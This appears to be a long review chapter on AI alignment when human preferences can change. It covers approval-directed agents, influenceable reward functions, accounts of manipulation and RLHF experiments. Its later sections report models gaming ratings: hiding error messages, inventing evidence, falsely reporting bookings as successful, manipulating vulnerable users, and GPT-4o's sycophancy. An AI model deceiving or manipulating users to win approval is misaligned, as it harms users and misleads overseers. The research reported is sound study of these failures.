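To find φ, a program searches for two translations between the models, one in each direction, that let each model simulate the other. If the program translates a state into the other model, predicts the effect of an action there and translates the result back, it should get nearly the same prediction as it would from the original model. The two models should also predict nearly the same observations.

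De Blanc tested this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent first believes the corridor has four places, then discovers that it has five. The best translation from ten runs matched the old ends with the new ends and split the new middle place almost equally between the two old inner places. The right-hand end kept its value of 1 and every other place got 0, as one would hope. But if the goal had been to stand in the second place from the left, the same translation would have given the new middle place a value of about 0.5. The search uses only the models' behavior, so it can't determine whether the designers would agree with that value.

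De Blanc presents the method as ad hoc. It covers only models with a finite number of states and is too slow for large ones. With the bridge classifier, the AI can instead retrain the classifier on the original examples whenever the model changes. This keeps people's judgements in the process but doesn't remove the confusion between bridges and things labelled as bridges.

Changing an agent's model of the world can be harmful even if its beliefs stay the same. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent whose reward function takes the agent's beliefs as input. The old model represents "90% sure of state 1" as (0.9, 0.1), and the new model represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). If nobody adjusts the reward function, the agent starts doing the opposite of what it did before. An agent that foresees this may try to keep its old model, even if a new one would improve its understanding.

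### Approval-directed agents

An approval-directed agent doesn't need a translation of everything its operator values, only an estimate of the operator's opinion of its next action. In *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano defines the value of an action *a* as

V(a) = how good the operator would consider a to be, upon reflection

and the agent takes the action with the highest value. *In defense of maximization*, also by Christiano, describes how this could work in practice. The system takes most actions without involving anyone, but its overseer reviews a small fraction of them beforehand. The system chooses each action to get the highest approval in case the overseer reviews it.

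Christiano argues that actions are much easier to judge than outcomes. People might have to understand billions of years of history and settle every question about what they value to judge a whole future, but they need to know only what the AI knows to judge an action. Suppose an AI has to choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. The judge only has to work out which box is more likely to hold the diamond given the AI's evidence and thinking time, not which one actually does. People could actually do this much reflection, with help from other AI systems, and their verdicts could serve as training data.

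The design also makes correction simple. An AI might consider dissecting its user's brain to learn more about the user's values, but it can easily predict that the user would object. If it has instructions to shut down and thinks it could be more useful by staying on, its choice depends on whether the user would approve of its staying on. Designers can also leave some hard theoretical questions open, such as which decision theory is right, because the operator would give a low score to any repugnant action their current theory recommended.

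This removes the AI's incentive to carry out plans such as the weeks of persuasion, because Anna rates them before they have had any effect on her. It doesn't remove every incentive to influence her. If people rate proposed actions by looking at them, training favours the proposals with the highest ratings, and some may be rated highly because merely viewing them distorts a person's judgement. Christiano notes that some safety researchers consider this a deal-breaker. An action can also win approval without any manipulation, because the judge overlooks one of its consequences, and an AI that searches through enough actions will tend to find the ones that people misjudge. Christiano considers it a big open question whether a week or so of assisted reflection could prevent this.

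Outsiders might also influence the AI's predictions. Christiano mentions that they could run many simulated copies of the system, so that it no longer predicts what its real operator would say. This threat resembles the attacks on formal definitions that use program length to identify their target.

Byrnes (2026), in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, tries to keep the idea without the training methods that Christiano proposed for it, which Byrnes doesn't expect to work very well. He takes up two difficulties that Demski raised. A powerful AI would probably have to evaluate billions or trillions of plans, far too many for people to inspect, so it needs a learned stand-in for the human judge. The stand-in may differ from the person it imitates, and it is limited by what that person knows. For example, an AI inventing new nanotechnology might consider "metastable covalent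 plasma flux resonances", a phrase Byrnes uses because a present-day supervisor wouldn't understand it.

Byrnes draws his evidence that the approach might work from human psychology. For example, Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty, and wants Hugh's approval. Alex could get it by tricking Hugh into thinking he is honest. The trick might succeed, but when Alex considers it, he imagines Hugh being appalled, so the plan feels bad and he drops it. Byrnes attributes this to an innate reward in the brain that he calls "Approval Reward". He concludes that a generally intelligent mind can judge its plans this way, though he has no plan for building an AI that does.

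The comparison shows that such a motive is possible but not that it is reliable. Byrnes accepts that Alex may trick Hugh if other motives are stronger. Alex also responds to an imagined Hugh, and the real Hugh may care less about honesty. A commenter asked what would correct the imagined judge if its approval drifted away from what is good. Another suggested that an AI might come to seek approval from a group of AIs instead of from people.

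Tom could still influence the assistant even if it had a perfect stand-in for Anna. If he types on her phone, the assistant may overestimate how highly she would rate a pizza. If he talks about pizza all afternoon, he will have persuaded Anna by the time she judges the order at dinner, whereas a goal tied to her wishes that morning would still call for soup. And if he puts the account in his own name, the assistant may start asking what Tom would approve of. Christiano leaves open how to define "the user", a problem that goal-directed designs would also have to solve.

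## What if the preferences themselves can be changed?

After Tom talks about pizza all afternoon, Anna really does want pizza. An assistant that orders one has correctly inferred what she wants, but the assistant could also have talked her into wanting it. Assistance games exclude this possibility by assuming that θ, what the human wants, stays fixed. If θ can change, an AI can raise its score by changing what people want and then accurately reporting their new preferences.

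People's preferences also shift when nobody is steering them. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked more than 400 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the choices over three to five sessions. Within two weeks, people changed their answer to a repeated choice between 6% and 20% of the time on average, and more often when the choice was hard. Some participants seemed to settle on a simpler way of deciding, while others varied more or less at random. An AI should presumably follow a change of mind and ignore a lapse of attention, but the choices alone don't show which is which.

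### Reward functions that change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a model for such cases. At each step, the world is in a state *s* and the person is in a "cognitive state" θ, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's action *a* can affect both, so the model specifies

P(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

where s′ and θ′ are the states at the next step. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, R_θ. In one example, Bob doesn't want an AI to show him conspiracy theories, even if he were to start believing them. If he did become a believer, he would want to see them all the time, even if he were later to stop believing.

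No policy is best according to both of Bob's reward functions, so Carroll and colleagues call the situation normatively ambiguous. They assume that the AI knows both functions and how its actions change them, so better learning wouldn't remove the ambiguity.

To say that an AI has influenced Bob, one needs to know what would have happened otherwise. Carroll and colleagues imagine an "inaction policy", under which the AI does nothing at every step. Bob may still change, because he reads books and talks to friends. The natural reward evolution is the probability distribution over the sequences of reward functions he would go through in that case. A policy π influences his reward function if it leads to a different distribution:

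P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | inaction)

An objective creates an influence incentive if every optimal policy for it changes people's preferences, compared with doing nothing. The definition depends on what "doing nothing" means, which is clear enough for a chatbot that can stay silent but less clear for a news feed that always has something at the top.

### Calm news and angry news

Suppose an AI picks one article a day for a reader over ten days. At first, the reader values a calm article at 5 and an angry one at 3. Reading a single angry article permanently changes these values, starting the next day, to 1 for calm articles and 9 for angry ones. If the AI does nothing, the reader gets a default feed of calm articles and their values stay the same.

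| Feed over ten days | Scored by initial preferences | Scored moment by moment | Scored by final preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm every day | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Angry every day | 30 | 84 | 90 |

An AI that serves the initial preferences sticks to calm news. One that serves the reader's preferences moment by moment changes the reader, accepting a score of 3 on the first day to get 9 on each of the remaining nine days. Its total is already higher after two days, at 12 instead of 10. An AI that serves the final preferences has an even stronger reason to change the reader, because the changed reader's judgement also applies to the first day. It would do so even if the feed lasted only one day, since that day would score 9 instead of 5.

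Neither AI forges evidence. If asked on the tenth day, the reader will honestly say that the angry feed is excellent. A goal that refers to final preferences is riggable because the AI can choose what those preferences will be.

Serving the initial preferences can block a change that many people would welcome. Suppose the calm articles are celebrity gossip and the angry ones are science reporting, with all the numbers the same. Someone who finds science mildly interesting would come to love it after reading a little and lose their taste for gossip. Many people would call that change education. The AI that serves initial preferences would always choose gossip, because a science article scores 2 points less, and it would go on choosing gossip even if a friend got the reader interested in science.

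The two stories have the same mathematical structure, so no rule based only on that structure can permit one and forbid the other. Carroll and colleagues make this point about the example of Bob, which also has versions where the influence seems desirable.

### Eight answers to whose judgement counts

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for an AI whose user's preferences can change. The last column of the table shows how each one applies to the news example.

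| Objective | Preferences that score each step | Feed it chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at that step | Angry |
| Final reward | Those the person has at the end | Angry |
| Initial reward | Those the person had at the start | Calm |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had at that step under inaction | Calm |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those the person has at that step, but the AI must not alter the natural reward evolution | Calm |
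| Myopic reward | Those the person has at that step, and the AI ignores all later steps | Calm |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designers consider correct | Depends on the designers |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have, none of which may rate the result below inaction | Calm |

The five objectives that choose calm news would also keep the other reader on gossip.

Real-time reward encourages an AI to influence a person whenever the changed person would be easier to please. Carroll and colleagues prove this for cases with two reward functions and an irreversible change. If the AI can earn a higher average reward after the change than it could without it, the best policy over a long enough period is to make the change. For Bob, the first conspiracy theory scores −100 and each later one +100, so converting him yields a net gain from the third one on. Recommender systems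 that learn from clicks have an objective close to real-time reward, because each click reflects the user's state of mind at the time.

The case for final reward is that people judge best in hindsight, but it also leaves the AI free to shape those later judgments. Standard RLHF resembles final reward, since people compare a chatbot's answers after reading them.

Initial reward leads to what Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in. If Bob is a believer when the AI learns his preferences, and he later stops believing, the AI will convert him back. Initial reward can also lead the AI to push people away from their initial preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He would never try by himself, so the AI talks him into it. He then hates the life, but the AI keeps him at it because his earlier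 self would have wanted that. The AI can't affect what Derek initially wanted, so its learning process is uninfluenceable, but it still has a strong incentive to change him.

Natural shifts reward is the counterfactual repair from the child's career example, with inaction as the default policy. It allows for changes that would have happened anyway, but it can exaggerate them. Suppose there is a probability *p* that, without the AI, the news reader would have come to prefer angry news by a certain day. On that day, a calm article scores 5 − 4*p* and an angry one 3 + 6*p*. Once *p* exceeds 0.2, the AI shows the angry article, which turns a one-in-five risk into a certainty. An AI with this objective also gives up on helping people improve in ways they wouldn't have managed alone.

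Constrained real-time reward rules out all influence, good and bad. Nearly anything a useful system does will affect its users a little, and in most of the examples Carroll and colleagues consider, the constraint allows only inaction.

An AI with myopic reward ignores both the future benefits and the future harms of changing people. An exaggerated headline gets a click today but makes readers trust the feed less tomorrow. A myopic recommender keeps showing such headlines, while one that planned ahead would stop. Shortening an AI's planning horizon can therefore remove some incentives to influence people and create others.

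Privileged reward works only if the designers chose the right preferences. Carroll and colleagues classify coherent extrapolated volition as a privileged-reward approach. Derek's case is a problem here too, because serving even the right preferences may require changing the person so that they no longer have those preferences.

Their own proposal is ParetoUD, short for "Pareto-unambiguous desirability". It lets the AI influence people only if every version of the person that could come about rates the result at least as highly as inaction. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that can't be improved for one version without making it worse for another. The angry feed fails because the initial reader values it at 30 and the default feed at 50. But this result depends on the default. If inaction left the reader with no news, which both versions valued at 0, the angry feed would be better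 for both and would pass. More often, ParetoUD is too cautious, and inaction may be the only policy that passes.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers have to choose between such caution and a contestable judgement about which influence is acceptable.

### Limits on influence, and what caution costs

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) choose the second course. They think AI systems will inevitably shape what people want, and that designers should therefore limit how the systems do it. One limit concerns conflict between the layers of a person's preferences, which run from momentary urges through goals and identity to basic values. A feed that satisfied an urge to read angry news while undermining the reader's commitment to staying fair-minded might break this limit.

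Another limit, "reflective endorsement", requires that the person doesn't end up wishing the AI had taken some readily available alternative. The angry feed meets this requirement because the changed reader wouldn't prefer anything else. Reflective endorsement therefore has the same weakness as final reward, so Kanwal and Tran's limits on manipulation would have to exclude the angry feed, and those limits first require a definition of manipulation.

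Caution can also do harm slowly. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a population in which everyone has a personal assistant. Each assistant's picture of its user, *M*, is a running average of the user's past values, *V*, and the assistant pulls the user towards that picture:

M(t + 1) = (1 − λ) × M(t) + λ × V(t)

pull on the user = α × (M(t) − V(t))

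where λ is how quickly the assistant updates its picture and α is how strongly it influences the user. Suppose changing circumstances call for values that move 1 unit a year, and people close half of the remaining gap each year through experience. Without an assistant, their values settle about 2 units behind their circumstances. With λ at 0.1 and α at 0.2, and leaving out the influence of friends, they end up 6 units behind. The assistant isn't trying to hold anyone back. It serves people as they recently were, and they are drawn to what it offers.

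Users may not notice, because in this model they trust an assistant that resembles them, even if both have fallen behind changes around them. Tomašev and colleagues measure the harm against values that suit current conditions. They acknowledge that resisting those conditions is sometimes right, in which case the lag would be good.

### When is a change of values legitimate?

*The Value Change Problem*, a series of posts by Nora Ammann, argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones, and treats both dangers as parts of one problem. Ammann holds that legitimacy depends on how a change comes about. Asking whether the new values are better doesn't help much, because the change also alters the standard the person would use to answer.

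Ammann compares three people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects that he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening and going to concerts until he enjoys it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley has no opinion about jazz, but a recommendation system keeps playing videos about it, and a few weeks later Finley is obsessed. Daniel's change seems legitimate and Elsa's doesn't, although both end up with the same taste. Finley's case falls somewhere in between. Ammann proposes that legitimacy depends on how far people direct the change themselves and whether they can slow, stop or reverse it.

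By this standard, the reader who discovers science would need some say in the change. An AI that offered a science article, explained why, and made it easy to return to gossip would do better than one that changed the feed without telling the reader. The permanence of the change counts against both versions of the example.

One commenter thought the standard too strict, comparing some changes to a rope bridge that is dangerous to stop on halfway. A person might sensibly agree to a change they couldn't interrupt, if they would also endorse it with more knowledge. Ammann saw the appeal but doubted that each person has a single better-informed self whose verdict anyone could consult. Ammann also accepted that insisting on legitimacy means giving up some good outcomes. For example, it would rule out pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful.

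Consent is not a complete test either. Someone may willingly take a medicine that alters their mood without knowing how it will affect them. Children don't choose most of their education and can't stop it when they like. Ammann names parenting and education as cases the proposal still has to account for.

### What counts as manipulation?

Philosophers have tried to answer the narrower question of what makes an influence manipulative. Manipulation is usually neither rational persuasion nor coercion, but the same is true of some influences that aren't manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in March 2026, groups the main accounts under three ideas and gives counterexamples to each.

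On the first account, manipulation bypasses reason. Subliminal advertising would be a clear case if it worked as people imagine. But someone who gives in to nagging or a guilt trip has usually thought about the decision, so a strict version of this account leaves out those cases. A popular variant defines manipulation as hidden influence, yet a teenager who nags for a new phone hides nothing. A looser version covers any influence that doesn't work through reasons, but it would count dressing up for a job interview as manipulation.

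A second account treats manipulation as trickery. The manipulator tries to give someone a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, a misplaced fear or too much attention to something unimportant. This explains Iago, who fills Othello with groundless suspicion, but not peer pressure, which may involve no deception. In the most influential version, as *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes it, the state of mind has to be faulty by the manipulator's own standards. That version fits an AI badly, because a news system that has learned only that angry articles hold attention has no standard for when anger is appropriate, and so couldn't manipulate anyone. If the standard is objective instead, somebody has to say which beliefs are false and which emotions are out of place.

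The third account defines manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion, as when a patient takes a drug because the doctor would otherwise be upset. This covers nagging but not Iago's trickery. Many of its supporters claim only that some manipulation works this way. Several philosophers define manipulation as either trickery or pressure, which fits more cases but doesn't explain what the two have in common.

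Education, advertising and advice show where the accounts disagree.

| Account | Education | Advertising | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | Allows argument, but condemns habits that children learn before they can question them | Condemns images that work by association, but may allow a one-sided list of facts | Condemns wording chosen for its effect on an unthinking listener |
| Trickery | Allows true lessons, so people who disagree about the truth will disagree about the verdict | Condemns a cigarette advertisement that suggests vitality | Condemns exaggeration, but is unclear about true statements that mislead |
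| Pressure | Condemns strict grading, which makes it costly not to study | Allows most of it, because people can ignore it at no cost | Condemns the doctor who would be upset |

None of the rows matches what most people think about all three activities. Advice is especially awkward because there may be no neutral way to give it. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90% survive than if they hear that 10% die, and a surgeon has to say one or the other first. Some philosophers infer that choosing the more persuasive wording isn't manipulation, since some influence is inevitable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a man on a crowded subway train is bound to bump into people, but this doesn't excuse deliberately bumping a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes. Similarly, a news feed has to put some article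 first, but that doesn't justify choosing the one that will change the reader in the most profitable way.

### Can an AI tell explanation from manipulation?

Armstrong argued in a blog post that an AI can't tell value learning from manipulation without some knowledge of human values. He had previously expected that somebody could define manipulation without that knowledge. He also pointed out that almost any AI design creates an incentive to manipulate people. An AI that needs people's help has a reason to influence what they do, and a friendly AI has a reason to influence their state of mind, because it aims to make them happy.

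Even if such an AI is perfectly well-meaning, when it tells someone something important it will simplify, leave out details, stress what helps and play down what would confuse. A clever manipulator does the same. Requiring honesty won't separate them, because true statements can mislead, and even the order of a complete, true account can sway a listener. The remaining difference seems to be whether the listener ends up with a better understanding. But understanding is hard to measure, and an AI rewarded for producing it is again aiming to put people into a particular state of mind.

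The person whose question had prompted the post replied that this shows only that simple definitions fail, and that a better one may exist. He also thought that improved understanding wouldn't be enough to rule out manipulation. For example, a gambler might believe that one slot machine pays 1 on average and another pays 2, when they really pay 1/2 and 2/3. The gambler plays the second machine, which is the right choice. If someone then shows them a long run of true results from the second machine, they learn that it pays about 2/3 and switch to the first. Their beliefs are now more accurate, but they are worse off. He would call this manipulation if someone did it on purpose.

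Another commenter asked whether Armstrong's reasoning made every teacher a manipulator, since teachers also aim to change what is in people's heads and seem able to measure understanding well enough. Armstrong answered that some religious groups do regard secular schooling as indoctrination. He didn't think it was impossible to tell teaching from indoctrination, but said people have to use some of their own values to do it. Greater understanding tends to bring other changes, such as less respect for traditional practices. Armstrong generally welcomed those changes but saw why people with different values might object.

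The same commenter suggested defining explanation instead of manipulation, much as security engineers prefer to list what is allowed rather than what is forbidden. An AI could choose the facts most valuable to the listener, given the listener's present beliefs and preferences. A critic answered that the listener's expectations are the wrong guide, because listeners never expect free information to harm them, though the gambler's example shows that it can. Armstrong accepted that explanation could be defined, but he wasn't confident that a definition could exclude manipulation.

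Armstrong did not think the situation was hopeless. People could still ban extreme practices, and an AI whose values were closer to theirs would have less need to manipulate them. He agreed with a commenter who proposed starting from a rough model of what people approve of, and said that such a model has to contain some human values but not all of them.

### The circle

If Armstrong is right, an AI that learns people's values has a circular problem. To learn them accurately, it must avoid influence that would corrupt its evidence or the values themselves, but it can't recognise that influence without already knowing something about the values.

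The news example shows how the circle can do damage. Suppose the AI isn't sure whether turning its reader towards angry news would be legitimate. If it would be, the reader's final preferences count, and if not, the initial ones do. With probability *p* that the change is legitimate, the angry feed is worth

90 × p + 30 × (1 − p) = 30 + 60p

while the calm feed is worth 50 in either case. The AI therefore makes the change as soon as p exceeds 1/3, even if it thinks the change is probably illegitimate. If it tries to settle the matter by asking readers who have already changed, most of them may well say that they are glad, which raises p further. Readers who haven't changed are no safer as judges, because they might also reject the change that leads to science.

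One option is to set the standard before the influence starts. Anna could say in the morning which kinds of persuasion she will accept that day, and the assistant could treat her answer as fixed. This is less restrictive than fixing her preferences, because she can agree to an honest debate without knowing what she will conclude. Carroll and colleagues suggest a related extension of their model, in which people could rate changes from one reward function to another. But people's ideas about fair influence also develop, and Anna's answer would be limited by what she understood that morning. Tom could also have influenced her answer by talking to her at breakfast.

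Economists and philosophers who try to correct preferences face a similar problem. Some exclude choices that people make under the influence of addiction, and others "launder" preferences to remove bias. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues that each of these repairs needs a standard from outside the preferences. The circularity is therefore less of a problem for an AI that gets part of its standard from a source other than the person it serves.

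### Aligning AI to the norms of its role

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) propose such a standard in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They argue that an AI should follow norms suited to its role and agreed on by the people it affects. The AI would then learn from a user's preferences how to do its job well, but satisfying them would no longer be its target.

They accept that some preference change fits the older approach. If Anna stops ordering a dish because she learns it contains nuts, an assistant could have served the preferences she would have had with full information. But when a person's values change through a new way of life, a slow drift or an oppressive environment, the new preferences aren't better informed than the old ones, and an assistant can't tell which to follow by getting more information.

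Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest starting from the ideal of a good human assistant when designing a general AI assistant. A good assistant doesn't claim to be certain what someone wants. When options are hard to compare, it helps the person decide without pretending to know the answer. It lets people develop their values through exploration and reflection, and doesn't manipulate them. It also considers others, so it may refuse a request to harm someone.

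A news service might adopt the norm that an editor doesn't make readers angrier to keep their attention. An AI that followed this norm would reject the angry feed without working out which version of the reader had the correct preferences. Reporting on science wouldn't break the norm. The AI would still have to recognise when it was making readers angry to keep their attention, and terms such as "manipulate" in the assistant's norms would still need to be interpreted. But the interpretation would now come from a wider group of people, most of whom the assistant isn't trying to influence at the time.

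Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that current training already works partly this way. The people who compare a chatbot's answers usually judge which is more helpful, truthful or harmless, rather than which they would personally enjoy. Training on their judgements teaches the system a standard for its role, even though developers describe the process as learning human preferences.

They don't want one set of norms for every system or a simple majority vote on each. Most users might enjoy a chatbot that reproduced copyrighted stories, for example, but the copyright holders could reasonably have a veto. Such agreements can be influenced in the same way as individual preferences, though more slowly. A pizzeria could lobby for norms that let an AI be a little enthusiastic about pizza. And if AI systems write much of what people read, they can affect what those people later consider acceptable in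 an AI.

*Positive Alignment* (2026) later took up the proposal. It accepts that the standards of a role may sometimes override preferences, and insists that AI with a fixed character should respect users' autonomy rather than target them for persuasion.

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, share the doubts about preferences but object to negotiation. If the people negotiating hold bad values, the procedure may endorse them. Where bribery is normal, an assistant whose behavior was agreed locally might help its users pay bribes. Kazeev and Phan would instead set a fixed minimum for every system. Each system's objective would be competence, meaning that it solves the user's actual problem, and it would have to stay accurate, honest and lawful.

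They make honesty a strict limit because an AI that only pursued good outcomes would learn to deceive people for their own benefit. For example, exaggerating how well a treatment works may encourage patients to keep taking it. The limit would still let the AI choose its framing and emphasis, as an honest doctor does. Armstrong thought that freedom was enough for manipulation, so a fixed rule against falsehood would stop Tom's forged message but probably not his afternoon of talk. Someone must also decide what belongs in the minimum, and Kazeev and Phan devote part of their paper to the charge that it reflects one culture's values.

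Pattison (2025) defends preference-based methods in *The Non-Ideal Turn in AI Alignment*. Developers can make progress by repeatedly comparing outputs and fixing the harms they find, without first agreeing on what an ideal AI would do. In a 2026 article in *Philosophy & Technology*, Pattison argues that the lack of fixed principles is a strength when people disagree and circumstances change. This is a good answer to critics who want a complete theory before anyone acts, but it relies on people continuing to recognise harm. Carroll and colleagues warn that retraining a system on fresh preferences may not undo lock-in. If developers ask Bob again after he has come to believe conspiracy theories, he will say he wants more of them.

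## What has been observed in systems trained on human feedback?

Most chatbots learn partly from human ratings, so they offer some evidence of what a system does when people's approval raises its score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second program, the reward model, learns to predict which answers people prefer, and developers train the language model to score well with it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time judges it correct, and what score the reward model gives it, which is the only one of the three that the training uses.

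A model that flatters people might have a goal that refers to their approval, or it might just have a habit that earned high scores during training. Its answers can look the same either way, so the experiments below can't show that a trained model's goal refers to anyone's preferences. Nobody built these models to hold a prior over utility functions, as Dewey's agent does, so their failures don't refute that design or assistance games.

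Ratings are also an unreliable sign of what people prefer. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that in PRISM, a collection of human ratings of chatbots, identical content received ratings across the entire scale. People asked to rate a routine greeting, for example, may have no preference to report.

### What RLHF rewards when raters see only part of the work

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, studied raters who see only some of what a system has done. The raters estimate the value of each run from what they saw, and tend to choose the run with the higher estimate. With enough comparisons, RLHF teaches the system to maximise the raters' estimates. If J is the true average value of a policy and J_obs is the average of those estimates, then

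J_obs = J + average overestimation − average underestimation

Lang and colleagues compare the policy that RLHF favours with the policy that is actually best. "Deceptive inflation" means that raters overestimate the RLHF policy more than the best policy and also rate it higher overall. "Overjustification" means that raters underestimate the RLHF policy less than the best policy, but it performs worse.

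Assuming that the same events always look the same to the rater, they prove that if the two policies really differ, the system must do at least one of these things. RLHF's policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the best policy, so by the equation, overestimation has risen, underestimation has fallen, or both.

For example, suppose a failed software installation is worth −5, and hiding the error message lowers that to −6. A rater who sees a log without errors thinks it equally likely that the assistant hid a failure, worth −6, or never tried, worth 0. The rater's estimate is therefore −3, which is higher than the −5 for an honest failure, so the assistant learns to hide errors. If the rater is more suspicious, the assistant can instead learn to fill the log with unwanted detail. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting justifying last week's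 work and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

In four small simulations, standard RLHF never found the best policy. A version given what the rater would believe after each observation found it in three. In the fourth, a successful installation looked the same whether or not the assistant had suppressed error messages, so the rater's choices couldn't be used to infer a separate value for each case. This assistant hides information to get a better rating, whereas those studied by Emmons and colleagues sometimes hid it to help the user. The theorem shows that the objective itself creates the incentive to hide information for a better rating, but it doesn't show how often real systems do so.

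### A disputed experiment with human raters

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing to people. One model read a long story, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Another model wrote programs. The researchers hired 35 experienced readers to judge the answers, with three minutes for each, and ten students with programming experience to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each.

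| Task and source of reward | Change in human approval | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, passing the two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The outputs were hardly more correct after training than before. The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and the programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the tests that evaluators wrote for it. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the models misled people far less often. This supports the argument in *AssistanceZero* for rewarding the true goal instead of approval, at least in tasks where someone can check the answer.

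In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll attribute much of the effect to the training set-up. The question-answering model received such a short piece of each story that it couldn't have worked out the answer in about 87% of cases. The reward model received none of the story. Neither model had much chance to learn which answers were correct, but the question-answering model could still learn to sound convincing.

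Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the first row of the table with a newer model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward by becoming less accurate. When they cut the stories again, the new model did little better than chance, but reward didn't rise as accuracy fell, so the missing text can't be the whole explanation. They didn't repeat the study with human raters or retrain the models in the other two rows, although they found that the programming problems were also often cut short. One of the original researchers told them that the limited information was intentional, because human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the whole story either.

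The raters' mistakes were real, and Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. But the experiment is weak evidence that a well-run RLHF process would have the same effect. It mainly shows what a model may learn when it has little chance of being right and is rewarded for being persuasive.

### Targeting the people who are easiest to sway

A model trained on ratings from its users can adapt to the person who will rate it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. The model had already been through safety training.

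In one scenario, the assistant's booking tool failed in a way the user couldn't see, and the assistant learned to give false evidence by reporting that the booking had succeeded. In another, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The simulation assumed that those who tried it would enjoy it and give higher ratings afterwards. The assistant learned to leave out the risks, and many more users went ahead. This raised its ratings by changing what users did and felt, much as Tom got his pizza by talking Anna into wanting one.

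A third scenario involved people asking for emotional support. At first, every simulated user approved when the assistant encouraged harmful plans. The researchers then reduced the share of such users to 2% and gave them backgrounds suggesting they were gullible or dependent on the assistant. The assistant learned to recognise these users and encouraged only their harmful plans, and gave everyone else appropriate advice. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, it scored the same as before training.

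Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data, but it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some scenarios. In the booking scenario, the filter stopped the assistant from lying that bookings had succeeded, but the assistant began talking users out of booking, for example by mentioning bad weather in New York. Uesato and colleagues' tampering detector failed in a similar way when their agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time.

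Williams and colleagues also let the trained model reason privately before it answered. In that reasoning, it usually justified harmful advice as good for the user. That could mean it planned to manipulate people, but a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reaches an answer.

The study shows that training can produce selective manipulation without an attacker. It can't show how many real people would reward such behaviour, and the researchers call the smoking scenario unrealistic. Paid raters should be harder to target because a model usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer.

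### Flattery in public use

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and started withdrawing it four days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

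The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. But OpenAI had no specific test for flattery in its release process, and it released the update because its other tests looked good and the users who tried the model liked it.

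OpenAI measured the trial's success partly by thumbs-up ratings, which it had also rewarded in training. A model that has learned to win approval will tend to do well in such a trial, whether or not its answers are good. However, OpenAI changed several things at once, so the episode doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

Other developers have found similar problems with ratings from users. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on chatbots in public use, explains that users often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when thanks and compliments are common. They also tend to rate final answers but not the questions that lead up to them. A model trained to predict thumbs-up ratings therefore scored long answers higher than clarifying questions. Dewey's rule gives an agent a reason to ask when it is unsure, but training on these predicted ratings would discourage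 it from asking. The developers did not train directly on the predicted ratings and used them only as one of several scores for ranking candidate answers.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. They looked for exchanges that might distort a user's beliefs or value judgements, or lead the user to act against their own values. Fewer than one conversation in a thousand carried a risk of severely distorting the user's beliefs. In a separate set of conversations that users rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three harms received a thumbs-up more often than average.

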